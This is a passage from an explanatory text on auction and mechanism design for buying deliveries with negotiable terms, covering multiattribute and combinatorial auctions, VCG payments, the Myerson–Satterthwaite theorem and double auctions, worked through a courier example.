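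David and colleagues call their bidding strategy dominant, but a courier may do better with another bid if its rivals react to what they see, as in the earlier example with public bids. Auctions with rounds therefore usually have a weaker guarantee than sealed ones.

### A price for every configuration

An English auction on scores still makes the buyer's preferences public. Engel and Wellman consider this a major practical obstacle, because companies buy from the same suppliers repeatedly, and a supplier with some market power can exploit what it has learned. A buyer may also want to hide that it favours a particular supplier.

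Parkes and Kalagnanam designed two auctions in which suppliers see prices instead of a scoring rule. The buyer reports its values to an auctioneer, which can be a program that both sides trust, and the auctioneer keeps them secret. In the more general design, every configuration has its own price. Each round has four steps:

1. The auctioneer quotes a price for each configuration, starting high.
2. Each courier bids on the configurations that would earn it the most at these prices, including any that come within one step of the best. It stays out if all of them would lose it money.
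3. The auctioneer picks the bid that leaves the buyer best off. This provisional winner's bid stands in the next round.
4. If a losing courier has bid on a configuration, its price falls to one step below the lowest losing bid.

The auction ends when prices have stayed the same for two rounds. In straightforward bidding, an agent chooses the most profitable configurations at the current prices without trying to influence later prices.

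Suppose all four prices start at 40 euros and the steps are small. At first every courier bids on slow delivery to the depot, the cheapest job for each of them, and its price falls. At about 37 euros, Y would earn just as much from a slow delivery to the door for 40, so it bids on both. The door delivery would leave the buyer 8 euros better off, compared with 3 for the slow depot delivery, so Y becomes the provisional winner. X and Z keep losing, and the price of slow depot delivery falls further. At about 34, X would earn just as much from a fast delivery to the depot for 40, so it bids on that too. This would leave the buyer 12 euros better off, so X takes the lead and Y has to improve its offer.

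The next table shows where the prices end up, what the buyer would gain at each price and what each courier would earn.

| | Slow, depot | Fast, depot | Slow, door | Fast, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final price | 15 | 26 | 22 | 37 |
| Buyer's gain | 25 | 26 | **26** | 23 |
| Profit of X | −5 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Profit of Y | −2 | −6 | **2** | 2 |
| Profit of Z | 0 | −4 | −5 | −5 |

At these prices, the buyer can do no better than a slow delivery to the door, Y can do no better than to provide it, and neither X nor Z can make a profit on any delivery. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. Y could not get more than 22 euros, because the buyer would then prefer a fast delivery from X at 26. The result is the same as in the second-score auction, although no courier has seen the scoring rule.

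If only one courier can serve the buyer profitably, prices may stop falling before they reach the buyer's value. The auctioneer then offers the provisional winner a price equal to that value, and there is no deal if the winner refuses.

This design works for any preferences and costs, but when there are many terms it needs a huge number of prices and, in the worst case, a huge number of rounds.

### A price for every term

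Parkes and Kalagnanam's second design uses a price for each level of each term and a discount on the whole deal. It requires both values and costs to be additive. Those in the courier table are, so the auctioneer can quote a price for a basic delivery (slow, to the depot) and surcharges for fast delivery and for delivery to the door.

Prices again start high and fall as couriers lose. Once a price is below the buyer's value, it falls further only while every remaining courier is bidding on that item. In the example, the price of a basic delivery drops to about 20 euros, where X can no longer make a profit on it. The surcharges stop falling near the buyer's values of 12 and 8, because only X wants to offer faster delivery and only Y wants to come to the door.

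If prices stall for two rounds and at least two couriers remain, the auctioneer raises the discount by a step. Z leaves when the discount exceeds 5 euros and X when it exceeds 6. The table shows each courier's profit at a discount of 6. A dash means the courier does not offer the extra.

| | Basic delivery | Speed | Door | Discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 12 | 8 | −6 | |
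| Profit of X | 0 | 6 | – | −6 | 0 |
| Profit of Y | 3 | – | 5 | −6 | 2 |
| Profit of Z | 5 | – | – | −6 | −1 |

Y wins and charges 20 + 8 − 6 = 22 euros, as before. Without the discount, no set of prices would lead to this result, because the surcharge for speed would have to be at least 12 euros for the buyer to do without speed and at most 6 euros for X not to want to supply it. Parkes and Kalagnanam prove that separate prices are enough only if the winner is at least as good as the runner-up on every term, and the runner-up is at least as good as everyone else.

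Large steps make both designs less exact. In the designers' own example, three sellers compete to supply a car with a choice of colour and speed. With 20-dollar steps, the auction takes 14 rounds and ends at 120 dollars, while the exact second-score payment would be 130 dollars.

### How much the bids reveal

Parkes and Kalagnanam simulated both auctions to see how much private information each side reveals. They used four sellers and four terms with four levels each, and had everyone bid straightforwardly. They assumed an observer knows how costs rise with each term but not how much each term weighs in a particular seller's costs. After every round, they calculated how many weightings were still consistent with the bids, and they did the same for the buyer's values.

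With a price for every configuration, the sellers had revealed all their information by the end, while the buyer had kept about 20% of its own private. With a price for every term, the sellers kept 30% to 50% private and the buyer kept nothing. Running an auction in rounds therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, and the choice of prices affects whose information is revealed. These are averages of only ten runs, and a real observer would usually know less at the start. The auction with a price for every term also took more rounds on average, although its worst case is much shorter.

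The buyer could answer questions during the auction, such as which of two bids it prefers, instead of reporting all its values at the start. It would then never have to value a configuration that nobody offers. However, a buyer that has seen the sellers' bids can adjust its answers to get a lower price. Parkes and Kalagnanam say that such an auction should at least ensure that the buyer's answers are consistent from one round to the next.

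### Why couriers can follow the prices

Parkes and Kalagnanam prove that straightforward bidding is an ex post Nash equilibrium in both of their auctions as steps become very small. This means that if the other couriers bid straightforwardly, a courier cannot gain by holding back a bid, pretending to prefer another job or bidding differently in any other way, whatever anyone's costs are.

Y, for example, can't earn more than the 2 euros it gets by bidding straightforwardly. X keeps bidding until it has no profit left, and by then its offer is worth 26 euros to the buyer. The auctioneer always takes the offer that is best for the buyer, so Y can win only by leaving the buyer at least 26 euros. Y's configurations create at most 28 euros of surplus, which leaves Y at most 2. X and Z would have to leave the buyer 28 euros to beat Y, and would lose money.

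Unlike in a first-score auction, Y doesn't need to know or guess its rivals' costs. But it has to trust them to keep bidding in their own interest, which is unnecessary in a sealed second-score auction. The proof holds for any values the buyer reports at the start. The buyer can gain by misreporting them, but never more than the profit the winner would make under honest reporting, which is 2 euros here.

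### Prices for groups of terms

Neither design suits a buyer with many terms, some of which interact. The first needs too many prices, and the second, which prices each term separately, does not let the buyer value speed more at the station than at the depot. Separate prices are also risky for bidders, because a courier that bids on both "fast, station" and "slow, depot" could have to make a slow delivery to the station, which it never wanted.

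Engel and Wellman's auction uses the overlapping groups described earlier. If speed and storage both depend on the place, the auction sets a price for each combination of speed and place and for each combination of place and storage. The price of a configuration is the sum of its two combination prices, minus a common discount. The groups have to fit the buyer's preferences but not the sellers' costs.

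The auction first settles what each seller would deliver, then who wins and at what price. In the first phase, each seller bids on the configuration that would earn it the most. If a seller bids on a combination that isn't part of any configuration the buyer likes best at current prices, the price of that combination falls, which makes it a little less attractive to the seller and a little more attractive to the buyer. The phase ends when every remaining seller is bidding on something the buyer likes best. In the second phase, each seller sticks to one configuration and the discount rises until only one seller is left.

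In Engel and Wellman's worked example, two sellers can create surpluses of 45 and 25. The first phase takes nine rounds. The discount then rises in steps of 8, and the second seller drops out when it reaches 48. The winner receives 109, while a second-score auction would have paid it 115.

How far the surplus can fall below the maximum depends on the size of the steps and on how the groups overlap. With two overlapping groups, the shortfall is at most three steps if everyone bids straightforwardly. A seller that departs from straightforward bidding while the others keep to it can gain at most eight steps. With 10-cent steps, these limits are 30 and 80 cents, so the seller's gain is probably too small to make strategic bidding worthwhile.

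Smaller steps mean more rounds. In the simulations described earlier, the number of rounds grew exponentially with the size of the largest group but only slowly with the number of groups. The additive auctions took roughly 480 to 630 rounds. The grouped version achieved more surplus than the additive one, and usually still did when both were allowed the same number of rounds, except when there was time for fewer than 200 rounds and every term had a natural order, such as faster being better. Hundreds of rounds would exhaust human bidders, but software agents can get through them quickly. Engel and Wellman's program ran an auction with ten groups in about 11 seconds.

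The buyer also kept most of its preferences private. Even by pooling everything they saw, the sellers could have identified only 10% to 25% of the combinations as ones the buyer had favoured at some point. The buyer can shorten the auction by starting with prices closer to its own values, but this reveals more of those values.

### Jobs that share a trip

All the auctions so far have been for a single parcel. Suppose the buyer now has two parcels for the same street. One courier can deliver either of them for 12 euros or both for 15, because most of the cost is the trip. Two rivals each have room for one parcel and can deliver it for 10 euros.

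In two separate auctions with honest bids, each rival wins one parcel and the total cost is 20 euros. The courier with the larger van could bid 9 euros on each. If it wins both, it earns 3 euros, but if an unexpected bidder takes one, it has to make the trip for 9 euros and loses 3. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, call this danger "exposure risk". It disappears if the courier can bid 15 euros for both parcels or neither. An auction that allows such bids is a combinatorial auction.

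The bundle bid lowers the total cost by 5 euros, but the buyer may not benefit. VCG pays each winner the amount that its presence saves the buyer. The courier would receive 20 euros, the cost of using the two rivals, and keep the whole saving. If a second courier could deliver the pair for 16 euros, the winner would receive only 16. Bundle bids therefore help the buyer most when several couriers can combine the jobs.

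Deadlines can have the opposite effect. Suppose both parcels are due by 18:00 at opposite ends of town. A courier with one van may be able to deliver either for 12 euros but would have to hire a second van to deliver both. It then needs to bid 12 euros on each parcel on the condition that it wins at most one. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe the two standard rules. Under "OR" bidding, a bidder may win any number of its bids, and under "XOR" bidding, it can win only one.

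These auctions were originally meant for items linked in time. In 1982, Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin proposed one for airport runway slots, because an airline that gets a take-off slot also needs a landing slot at the right time elsewhere. A bundle can also sell for much more than the bids for its parts. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues recount that bids for the 70 separate plots of a California site came to about 164,000 dollars in 1922. After an appeal, the seller accepted 350,000 dollars for the whole site.

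### Describing many bundles briefly

Ten parcels can form 1,023 different bundles. If each parcel also has four possible configurations, a courier could in principle submit 9,765,624 different bids, so it needs a shorter way to describe its costs. The courier in the first example could say that it charges 12 euros for the first parcel on the street and 3 euros for each additional one.

Sandholm, in *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency*, draws on more than 500 corporate purchasing auctions and considers lists of bundle bids too limited for practical use. Suppliers in those auctions also used conditional discounts, discount schedules, side constraints and formulas based on what drives their costs. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues give the example of a haulier that offers up to ten vehicles on one leg of a route and up to twenty on another, provided the two numbers are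 within 50% of each other and total at most fifteen.

Rounds can also help couriers decide which bundles to consider. In a combinatorial clock auction, which governments use to sell radio spectrum, the auctioneer sets a price for each item and every bidder names the one bundle it wants at those prices. In a version for buying deliveries, the price for delivering a parcel would fall as long as more than one courier wanted the job. For the two parcels on one street, prices would fall until the rivals dropped out at just under 10 euros per parcel, and the first courier would deliver both for nearly 20 euros.

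A sealed round usually follows, in which bidders can improve their bids and add new bundles. To stop bidders from hiding their intentions until then, auctioneers often require each choice to be consistent with earlier ones. For example, if a courier chooses a parcel that pays 12 euros over one that pays 10, it cannot switch to the second when they pay 11 and 8. The pay for the second has fallen by more, so a courier whose costs had not changed would have no reason to switch.

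### Finding the best set of bids

The auctioneer has to find the cheapest set of bids that covers every parcel exactly once, which is called the winner determination problem. With two parcels it only has to compare a few sums, but there are 115,975 ways to divide ten parcels into bundles, and more than 51 trillion for twenty. Choosing the cheapest bid for each parcel doesn't work, because accepting one bid rules out every other bid that includes the same parcel.

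If bidders may bid on any bundle, finding the best set of bids is NP-hard. Computer scientists strongly suspect that any method that solves every case of such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Many real cases are much easier. If no bid covers more than two parcels and winning one bid never rules out another from the same courier, known algorithms find the best set quickly. Sandholm's company cleared its auctions with its own search algorithms, which look through a tree of possible choices.

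Under VCG payments, using a faster method that usually comes close to the best result can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the rival for the first parcel has a cost of 7 euros instead of 10, while the other bids stay the same. The fast method accepts bids in order of price per parcel and skips any that overlap with an accepted bid.

| Bid | Price | Price per parcel | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
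| First rival, first parcel | 7 | 7 | Accepted |
| Courier, both parcels | 15 | 7.50 | Skipped |
| Second rival, second parcel | 10 | 10 | Accepted |

The method chooses the two rivals for a total of 17 euros, although the courier would deliver both parcels for 15. To calculate the first rival's VCG payment, the auctioneer runs the method again without that rival's bid, and the courier wins both parcels for 15 euros. The second rival's cost is 10 euros, so the first rival receives 15 − 10 = 5 euros for a job that costs it 7. It could have avoided this loss of 2 euros by claiming a cost of 8, because the courier would then have won both parcels.

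With VCG payments, each bidder's profit is the total cost the method finds without that bidder, minus the total cost of the chosen set. The bidder can't influence the first total, so it wants the auctioneer to find the cheapest set. When the auctioneer can do this, it needs only honest bids. When the method makes mistakes, a bidder may be able to correct one by lying, as the first rival does when it reduces the total from 17 to 15 euros.

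One solution is for the auctioneer to pay the first rival 7.50 euros whenever it wins, because any bid below that amount wins. The rival then has no reason to lie, for the same reason as in a second-price auction, but the total cost is still 2 euros higher than necessary. This is more complicated for couriers that bid on several bundles, because a bid on one can affect what they win or earn on another. For an agent with only a handful of parcels, it is easier to calculate the exact optimum and keep the VCG payments.

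### Bundles with open terms

Bundle bids become more useful when the terms are also open to bidding. Suppose the buyer values each of the two parcels at 40 euros if it arrives tomorrow. Delivery today adds 12 euros of value for the first parcel and 2 for the second. A trip today costs the courier 17 euros with one parcel and 20 with both. The rivals charge 10 euros per parcel for delivery tomorrow and 16 for delivery today. The figures in brackets show the surplus.

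| | Both tomorrow | First today, second tomorrow | Both today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| Courier's cost | 15 (65) | 29 (63) | 20 (**74**) |
| Rivals' total cost | 20 (60) | 26 (66) | 32 (62) |

Considered alone, the second parcel should arrive tomorrow, since nobody would make a special trip today for 2 euros. An agent that sets each parcel's terms separately therefore hires the two rivals and creates a surplus of 66 euros. In a combinatorial scoring auction, the courier can offer to bring both parcels today, which raises the surplus to 74 euros. Under a second-score rule, the courier only has to match the best alternative score of 66, so it receives 28 euros and makes a profit of 8.

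Sandholm describes the same effect on a larger scale. When Procter & Gamble bought in-store displays, some suppliers bid on cardboard, printing or transport, while others offered finished displays. The software chose the best combination of bids, which also determined how the displays would be made. In auctions that left terms open, it also set the configuration of each item.

Sandholm, who founded the company that ran these auctions, reports that they covered more than 40 billion dollars of purchases and saved over 5 billion. In *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble*, Sandholm, Levine and colleagues (2006) report that Procter & Gamble bought more than 3 billion dollars' worth of goods and services through such auctions in two and a half years, and that the recommended choices would save 294.8 million dollars, or 9.6%. These figures come from the people who ran the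 auctions, so they are better evidence that such auctions work at this scale than of how much the auctions save.

Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that buyers using this company's software for large purchasing auctions often changed their constraints after the bids were in, for example by limiting the number of winners, and solved the problem again to compare the results. This helps a buyer see what each constraint costs. But suppliers then don't know in advance how the buyer will judge their bids, so unlike in the truthful designs above, they can't be sure that bidding their true costs is safe.

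## Handling private preferences on both sides

A buyer's values for speed and place may be private, like the couriers' costs. The mechanism must then give the buyer a reason to report them honestly too. VCG does this, but it needs a subsidy.

Suppose the buyer and all three couriers send sealed reports to a platform. If everyone is honest, the platform chooses a slow delivery to the door by Y, with a surplus of 28 euros. VCG then gives each agent a profit equal to what it adds to the total surplus. Without the buyer there would be no surplus, so the buyer gains 28 and pays 48 − 28 = 20 euros. Without Y the surplus would be 26, so Y earns 2 and receives 22 euros. The platform must cover the 2-euro difference between what the buyer pays and what Y receives.

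The buyer pays Y's reported cost for the job. In effect, it faces a price list made up of the lowest reported cost for each configuration: 15 euros for slow to the depot, 26 for fast to the depot, 20 for slow to the door and 35 for fast to the door. The buyer's report cannot change these prices, and the platform picks the configuration that looks best according to that report. If the buyer claims that the door is worth only 2 euros more than the depot, it gets fast delivery to the depot for 26 euros and gains 26 euros instead of 28. Y's payment is the buyer's value of 48 euros minus the 26 euros of surplus available without Y, so Y cannot change its payment either.

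The buyer's report affects what Y receives, so the two could collude. If the buyer reports 148 euros for a slow delivery to the door, it still pays 20, but the payment to Y rises to 27, the cost of the next-cheapest courier for that job. The platform loses the 7-euro difference.

With honest reports, the deficit equals the winner's lead over the runner-up. If the couriers' best surpluses are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 euros, the average lead with n couriers is 30/(n + 1). That is 15 euros with one courier, 7.50 with three and 2.73 with ten.

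### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer payment rule removes the deficit when one buyer faces one seller. Their theorem concerns a single item, or here a single fixed configuration, and makes these assumptions:

- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each is known only to its owner.
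- Each can lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral and have quasilinear preferences.

Under these conditions, no mechanism without a subsidy can at once be efficient, make honesty an equilibrium and give each side a non-negative expected profit once it knows its own value or cost. The theorem covers even mechanisms in which honesty is best only on average, so it is stronger than the first section's result for dominant strategies. A version of the revelation principle extends it to every form of haggling.

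The proof depends on how much profit a courier must expect in order to report its cost honestly. A courier with a cost of 20 euros could pretend that its cost is 21. It would then be paid the same as a courier whose cost really is 21, but would spend 1 euro less whenever the delivery went ahead. Its expected profit from honesty must therefore exceed the other courier's by about 1 euro times the probability of a deal. Adding up these differences, starting from the highest possible cost, gives the minimum expected profit at every cost. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

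These minimum profits depend only on which values and costs lead to trade, so they are the same for every efficient mechanism and can be calculated using VCG. If both intervals run from 0 to 60 euros, a single buyer who trades under VCG pays the courier's cost c, and the courier receives the buyer's value v. Each side gains v − c, but the trade creates only v − c in total, so the shortfall equals the entire gain from trade.

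More generally, the smallest average subsidy is the integral of

F(t) × (1 − G(t))

over the overlap, where F(t) is the probability that the cost is below t and G(t) the probability that the value is. A small overlap makes the problem mild. If the value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 euros and the cost anything from 0 to 45, full efficiency needs a subsidy of about 4.12 euros, while the average gain is about 27.52. A fixed price of 40 euros needs no subsidy and achieves about 97% of that gain.

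Parkes and Kalagnanam point out that the impossibility also applies to a buyer choosing among several suppliers and configurations. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) uses a general test for agents trading several things at once. An efficient, voluntary and balanced mechanism exists exactly when the cheapest version of VCG that everyone is willing to join has no deficit on average.

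### How much is lost without a subsidy

The standard example has one buyer and one courier. The buyer's value for the delivery and the courier's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 euros. Each names a price in secret. If the buyer's bid is at least the courier's ask, the delivery goes ahead at a price halfway between the two.

Suppose the courier asks for two thirds of its cost plus 15 euros, so that its asks are spread evenly between 15 and 55. If the buyer raises its bid b by a tiny amount, it wins some extra deliveries and gains v − b on each. But it also pays half the increase on every delivery it would have received anyway. The two effects balance when

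v − b = (b − 15)/2, or b = 2v/3 + 5.

The courier's ask is also the best response to this bid, so the strategies form an equilibrium. With a value of 48 euros and a cost of 20, the buyer bids 37, the courier asks 28.33, and they trade at 32.67. If the value is only 30, the buyer bids 25, which is below the ask, so they don't trade, although the delivery would have created 10 euros of surplus. They trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 15 euros, a quarter of the range.

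The next table compares this equilibrium with other rules. In the fourth row, a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Rule | Delivery takes place if | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, with a subsidy of 10 | Value exceeds cost | 10.00 | 100% |
| Split the difference | Value exceeds cost by 15 | 8.44 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 30 | Value is above 30 and cost below 30 | 7.50 | 75% |
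| Final offer by one side | The other side accepts | 7.50 | 75% |
| Platform maximises its profit | Value exceeds cost by 30 | 5.00 | 50% |

Splitting the difference achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, even though 7 out of 16 worthwhile deliveries fail, because the failed deliveries are those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better in this example. In the last row, the two sides can trade only through a platform that sets its own terms. The platform keeps 2.50 of the 5 euros on average by preventing worthwhile trades.

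The equilibrium requires each side to predict the other's bidding. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considers traders who reason only a step or two ahead. If they expect the other side to bid at random, they bid too aggressively, and the total gain falls well below its equilibrium level. But if they expect the other side to bid that aggressively, they bid less aggressively than in equilibrium, and the gain is higher. A platform can avoid this uncertainty by asking for the true v and c and shading them itself. It arranges the delivery if v exceeds c by at least 15 euros, and sets the price at (v + c + 30)/3, which is again 32.67 in the example. Reporting truthfully is then an equilibrium, and Crawford shows that, with evenly spread values and costs, this is also the most efficient truthful rule for traders who reason only a step or two ahead.

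Other distributions can give worse results. According to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026), the best balanced mechanism always achieves at least half of the possible gain on average, and no balanced mechanism can guarantee more. Finding the best mechanism requires knowing the distributions. The coin toss can be run without knowing them, although whoever makes the offer has to judge what the other side will accept. It guarantees about 37% of the possible gain, and in some cases achieves no more than 43.7%.

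A fixed price makes honesty a dominant strategy, but somebody has to choose the price well. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites McAfee's 2008 result that, if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any fixed price between the two medians achieves at least half of the possible gain. The guarantees for the best mechanism and the coin toss assume that values and costs are independent. If values and costs can move together, as on a busy day before a holiday, no balanced mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of that gain.

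These limits matter when a designer judges software agents by the deals they miss. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between language models and found that even the strongest models missed some of the possible gains from trade. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, so it is fairer to compare agents with the best feasible mechanism than with perfect efficiency.

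### When the theorem doesn't apply

The assumption about intervals is essential. Suppose a courier's cost is either 10 or 40 euros and the buyer's value is either 0 or 30. A fixed price of 20 euros is efficient, because both sides accept it whenever the value exceeds the cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an equivalent example and note that even a small probability of values in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

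In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that utility is quasilinear and find that efficient trade is generally possible if the agents' utility does not depend too strongly on their private information.

Another exception is shared ownership. Suppose two neighbours own a parcel locker together and one wants to buy the other out. A neighbour who exaggerates the locker's value may end up as the buyer and pay too much, and one who understates it may sell for too little. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* shows that shared ownership often allows efficient and voluntary trade.

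Figueroa and Skreta study trade between two agents with two different assets. If one agent owns both assets, efficient trade is impossible when they are complements but sometimes possible when they are substitutes. For example, a courier with two reserved loading slots, which pays a penalty for any it doesn't use, may be glad to give one up, so it has less reason to hold out for a high price. Their model allows for assets that are a burden to their owner, so the result for substitutes is less relevant to goods that anyone can throw away for free. If each agent starts with one asset, efficient trade is instead impossible for substitutes and sometimes possible for complements.

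### What a designer can give up

The simplest option is to give up the guarantee that the buyer reports its values honestly. Parkes and Kalagnanam's one-sided VCG auction charges the buyer the 22 euros that Y receives, so no outside money is needed. This is the outcome of a second-score auction, and the auctions with rounds in the previous section approximate it. As in those auctions, the buyer can gain up to Y's lead of 2 euros by understating its values, but this is risky because it can't see the costs and may end up with the wrong courier. The possible gain is small when competition is strong.

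A market with several buyers can instead give up a trade, as in McAfee's 1992 trade reduction, shown here for deliveries with fixed terms. Suppose three buyers value a slow delivery to the door at 48, 40 and 33 euros, and Y, Z and X can provide one each for 20, 27 and 31 euros. All three trades are worthwhile and together would create 43 euros of surplus. The platform cancels the least valuable trade, between the buyer at 33 and X at 31, and uses those two numbers as prices. The other two buyers pay 33 euros each, and Y and Z receive 31 each. These two trades create 41 euros of surplus, of which the platform keeps 4. Nobody can gain by lying, because the prices come from the traders who are left out.

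McAfee's rule first checks whether the cancellation is necessary. If there is also a buyer at 25 euros and a courier at 39, who can't trade profitably with each other, the rule tries their average, 32, as the price. All three better pairs can trade at 32, so the platform doesn't cancel a trade or keep any money. When a cancellation is necessary, only the least valuable trade is lost, which hardly matters in a market with hundreds of trades.

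With only one buyer, there may be just one trade to cancel. If the terms are fixed, a milder rule works, under which the buyer may either hire the cheapest courier at the second-lowest cost or walk away. Y would deliver to the door for 27 euros, and the trade would fail only if the buyer's value were between 20 and 27. The rule no longer works if the platform applies it to each configuration separately. The buyer would then be indifferent between a slow delivery to the depot by Z for 17 euros and a fast one to the door by Y for 37. Y could get the buyer to choose it by overstating its cost of delivering slowly to the depot, which sets the price of Z's delivery.

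The expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979, gives up dominant strategies and guaranteed participation. Each agent pays for the average effect of its report on the others, given what they might report. With one buyer, one courier and a range of 0 to 60 euros, one version has the buyer pay

15 + (v² − c²)/120

whether or not the delivery takes place. It goes ahead whenever v is greater than c. If the buyer reports r, its chance of a delivery is r/60, so it expects value of v × r/60 and pays r²/120 plus an amount that it can't influence. The difference is largest at r = v. The courier also does best to be honest, and the courier receives exactly what the buyer pays.

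A buyer with a value of v expects to gain v²/120 − 5 euros, which is negative for values below about 24.50. Buyers with such values would rather stay out, as would couriers with costs above about 35.50. Changing the constant of 15 helps one side only by hurting the other. VCG with an entry fee of 5 euros for each side would give each participant the same expected profit as this mechanism, so charging fees to cover VCG's deficit would also keep these buyers and couriers out.

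The mechanism makes more sense if people commit before they know how urgent each delivery will be. Before learning their values and costs, both sides expect to gain 5 euros per parcel, so a customer and a courier could reasonably sign up for a year. But the formula depends on everyone agreeing how likely each value and cost is.

| Mechanism | Honesty of couriers | Honesty of buyers | Efficient | Nobody expects to lose | Money |
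|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Dominant | Dominant | Yes | Yes | Deficit |
| One-sided VCG | Dominant | Not guaranteed | If the buyer is honest | Yes | Balanced |
| Trade reduction | Dominant | Dominant | Loses at most one trade | Yes | May leave a surplus |
| Expected externality | Best on average | Best on average | Yes | No | Balanced |
| Fixed price | Dominant | Dominant | No | Yes | Balanced |

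One-sided VCG is the best choice for a single parcel if there are several good couriers. If there is only one, its lead over the next-best alternative is the whole surplus, so the buyer has much more to gain by lying.

### Many buyers and many couriers

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers bid. When the terms are open, the platform must decide who trades with whom and what each courier delivers. *Bid expressiveness and clearing algorithms in multiattribute double auctions* (Engel, Wellman and Lochner, 2006) gives conditions under which the platform can make these decisions separately. The platform first finds the best configuration for each possible buyer-seller pair, then the best combination of pairs.

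Suppose a second buyer values slow delivery to the depot at 32 euros, and values fast delivery at 2 euros more and delivery to the door at 14 euros more. Each courier can take one parcel. The table shows the best configuration and its surplus for each pair of buyer and courier.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 26 (fast, depot) | 28 (slow, door) | 25 (slow, depot) |
| Second buyer | 15 (slow, door) | 26 (slow, door) | 19 (slow, door) |

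The best combination matches X with the first buyer and Y with the second, for a total of 52 euros. Taking the best pair first would match Y with the first buyer and leave Z for the second, for a total of 47. In the best combination, the first buyer gets a fast delivery to the depot, although a slow one to the door would have been best if it were the only buyer. With VCG payments, the buyers pay 26 and 22 euros while X and Y receive 27 each, so the platform still has a deficit of 6 euros.

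Finding the best combination is a standard transportation problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the market. A hundred buyers and a hundred couriers make 10,000 pairs to examine, but the number of configurations no longer affects the second step.

This shortcut restricts the bids traders can make. In *Information Feedback and Efficiency in Multiattribute Double Auctions* (Lochner and Wellman, 2008), a trader can list several configurations, with a price for each and a maximum total quantity. It can submit several such lists, but in each one, every configuration's price per unit must be constant, and the maximum must be the same whichever configurations it trades.

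A courier might not meet the second condition. Suppose Y has time for either two deliveries to the door or four to the depot, and four buyers have the first buyer's values. Slow door delivery creates 28 euros per parcel and slow depot delivery 23, so the pairwise step selects the door. But two door deliveries create only 56 euros in total, compared with 92 for four depot deliveries. These bids also can't express the discount for two parcels on one trip, or a buyer's wish to have all its parcels arrive at the same time.

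Lochner and Wellman give an example from computer manufacturing. A seller has one fast and one slow processor, and one large, one medium and one small memory module. The fast processor works with the large or medium module, and the slow one with the medium or small. If the seller offers both options for each computer, it may sell its only medium module twice. If it removes the medium module from one of the offers, it leaves out a computer it could have built.

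They simulated markets with ten buyers and ten such sellers to see how much this matters. When bidders could revise their bids after seeing prices, the market achieved over 97% of the possible surplus if production limits rarely constrained the sellers, and about 95% if they often did. A single round did almost as well in the first case but fell further behind in the second. Multiple rounds can therefore make up for much of what a simple bidding language leaves out. However, the simulated traders always bid their true values, so the results don't show how the market would perform if traders tried to manipulate it.

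Honesty is still hard to achieve on both sides. *Flexible double auctions for electronic commerce* (1998) examines auctions that set market-clearing prices for ordinary goods. These prices can make honesty optimal for single-unit buyers or single-unit sellers, but not for both at once, and not for traders who bid on several units. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves that the guarantee of half the possible gain extends to many traders. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) describes earlier work on combining take-it-or-leave-it offers with trade reduction, a method that approaches full efficiency as markets grow.

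### When one courier knows something about another's costs

All these mechanisms assume that each agent knows its own costs or values. Suppose instead that X has heard that the buyer's street will be closed tomorrow, but Y hasn't. The closure would add 5 euros to Y's cost of a slow delivery to the door. It wouldn't affect X's costs, because X would go to the depot today.

If the street is closed, Y's best surplus falls from 28 to 25 euros, which it can reach by coming to the door today. X can create a surplus of 26 euros, so it should get the job. More generally, X should deliver if its cost is below 27 euros when the street is closed, and below 24 when it is open. Suppose the platform asks X about both its cost and the closure, and pays the winner 27 euros if X reports a closure and 24 if it doesn't. With a cost of 26 euros, X will report a closure even when the street is open, because it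 then earns 1 euro.

The platform could pay X 1 euro for reporting an open street. That would remove the temptation to report a false closure if X's cost is 26 euros, but not if it is 25, because the false report would then earn 2 euros. If X's cost is 26.50, it would hide a real closure to collect the euro. If the platform instead paid 2 euros to a courier that reports a cost of 25 and 1 euro to one that reports 26, X would understate its cost.

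No other payments solve the problem. X's profit does not depend directly on whether the street is closed, so X will be honest about the closure only if both answers give it the same profit at every cost. As in the proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, the rate at which this profit changes with X's cost depends on X's chance of getting the job. Equal profits at every cost therefore require X to have the same chance of getting the job whether the street is open or closed. But efficiency requires different chances when the cost is between 24 and 27 euros.

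Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved a general version of this result in 2001. It applies when an agent's private information has several dimensions and affects other agents' payoffs differently from its own. If preferences are also quasilinear and information is independent across agents, efficient mechanisms that make honesty an equilibrium exist only in exceptional cases. Unlike in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, neither a subsidy nor compulsory participation helps.

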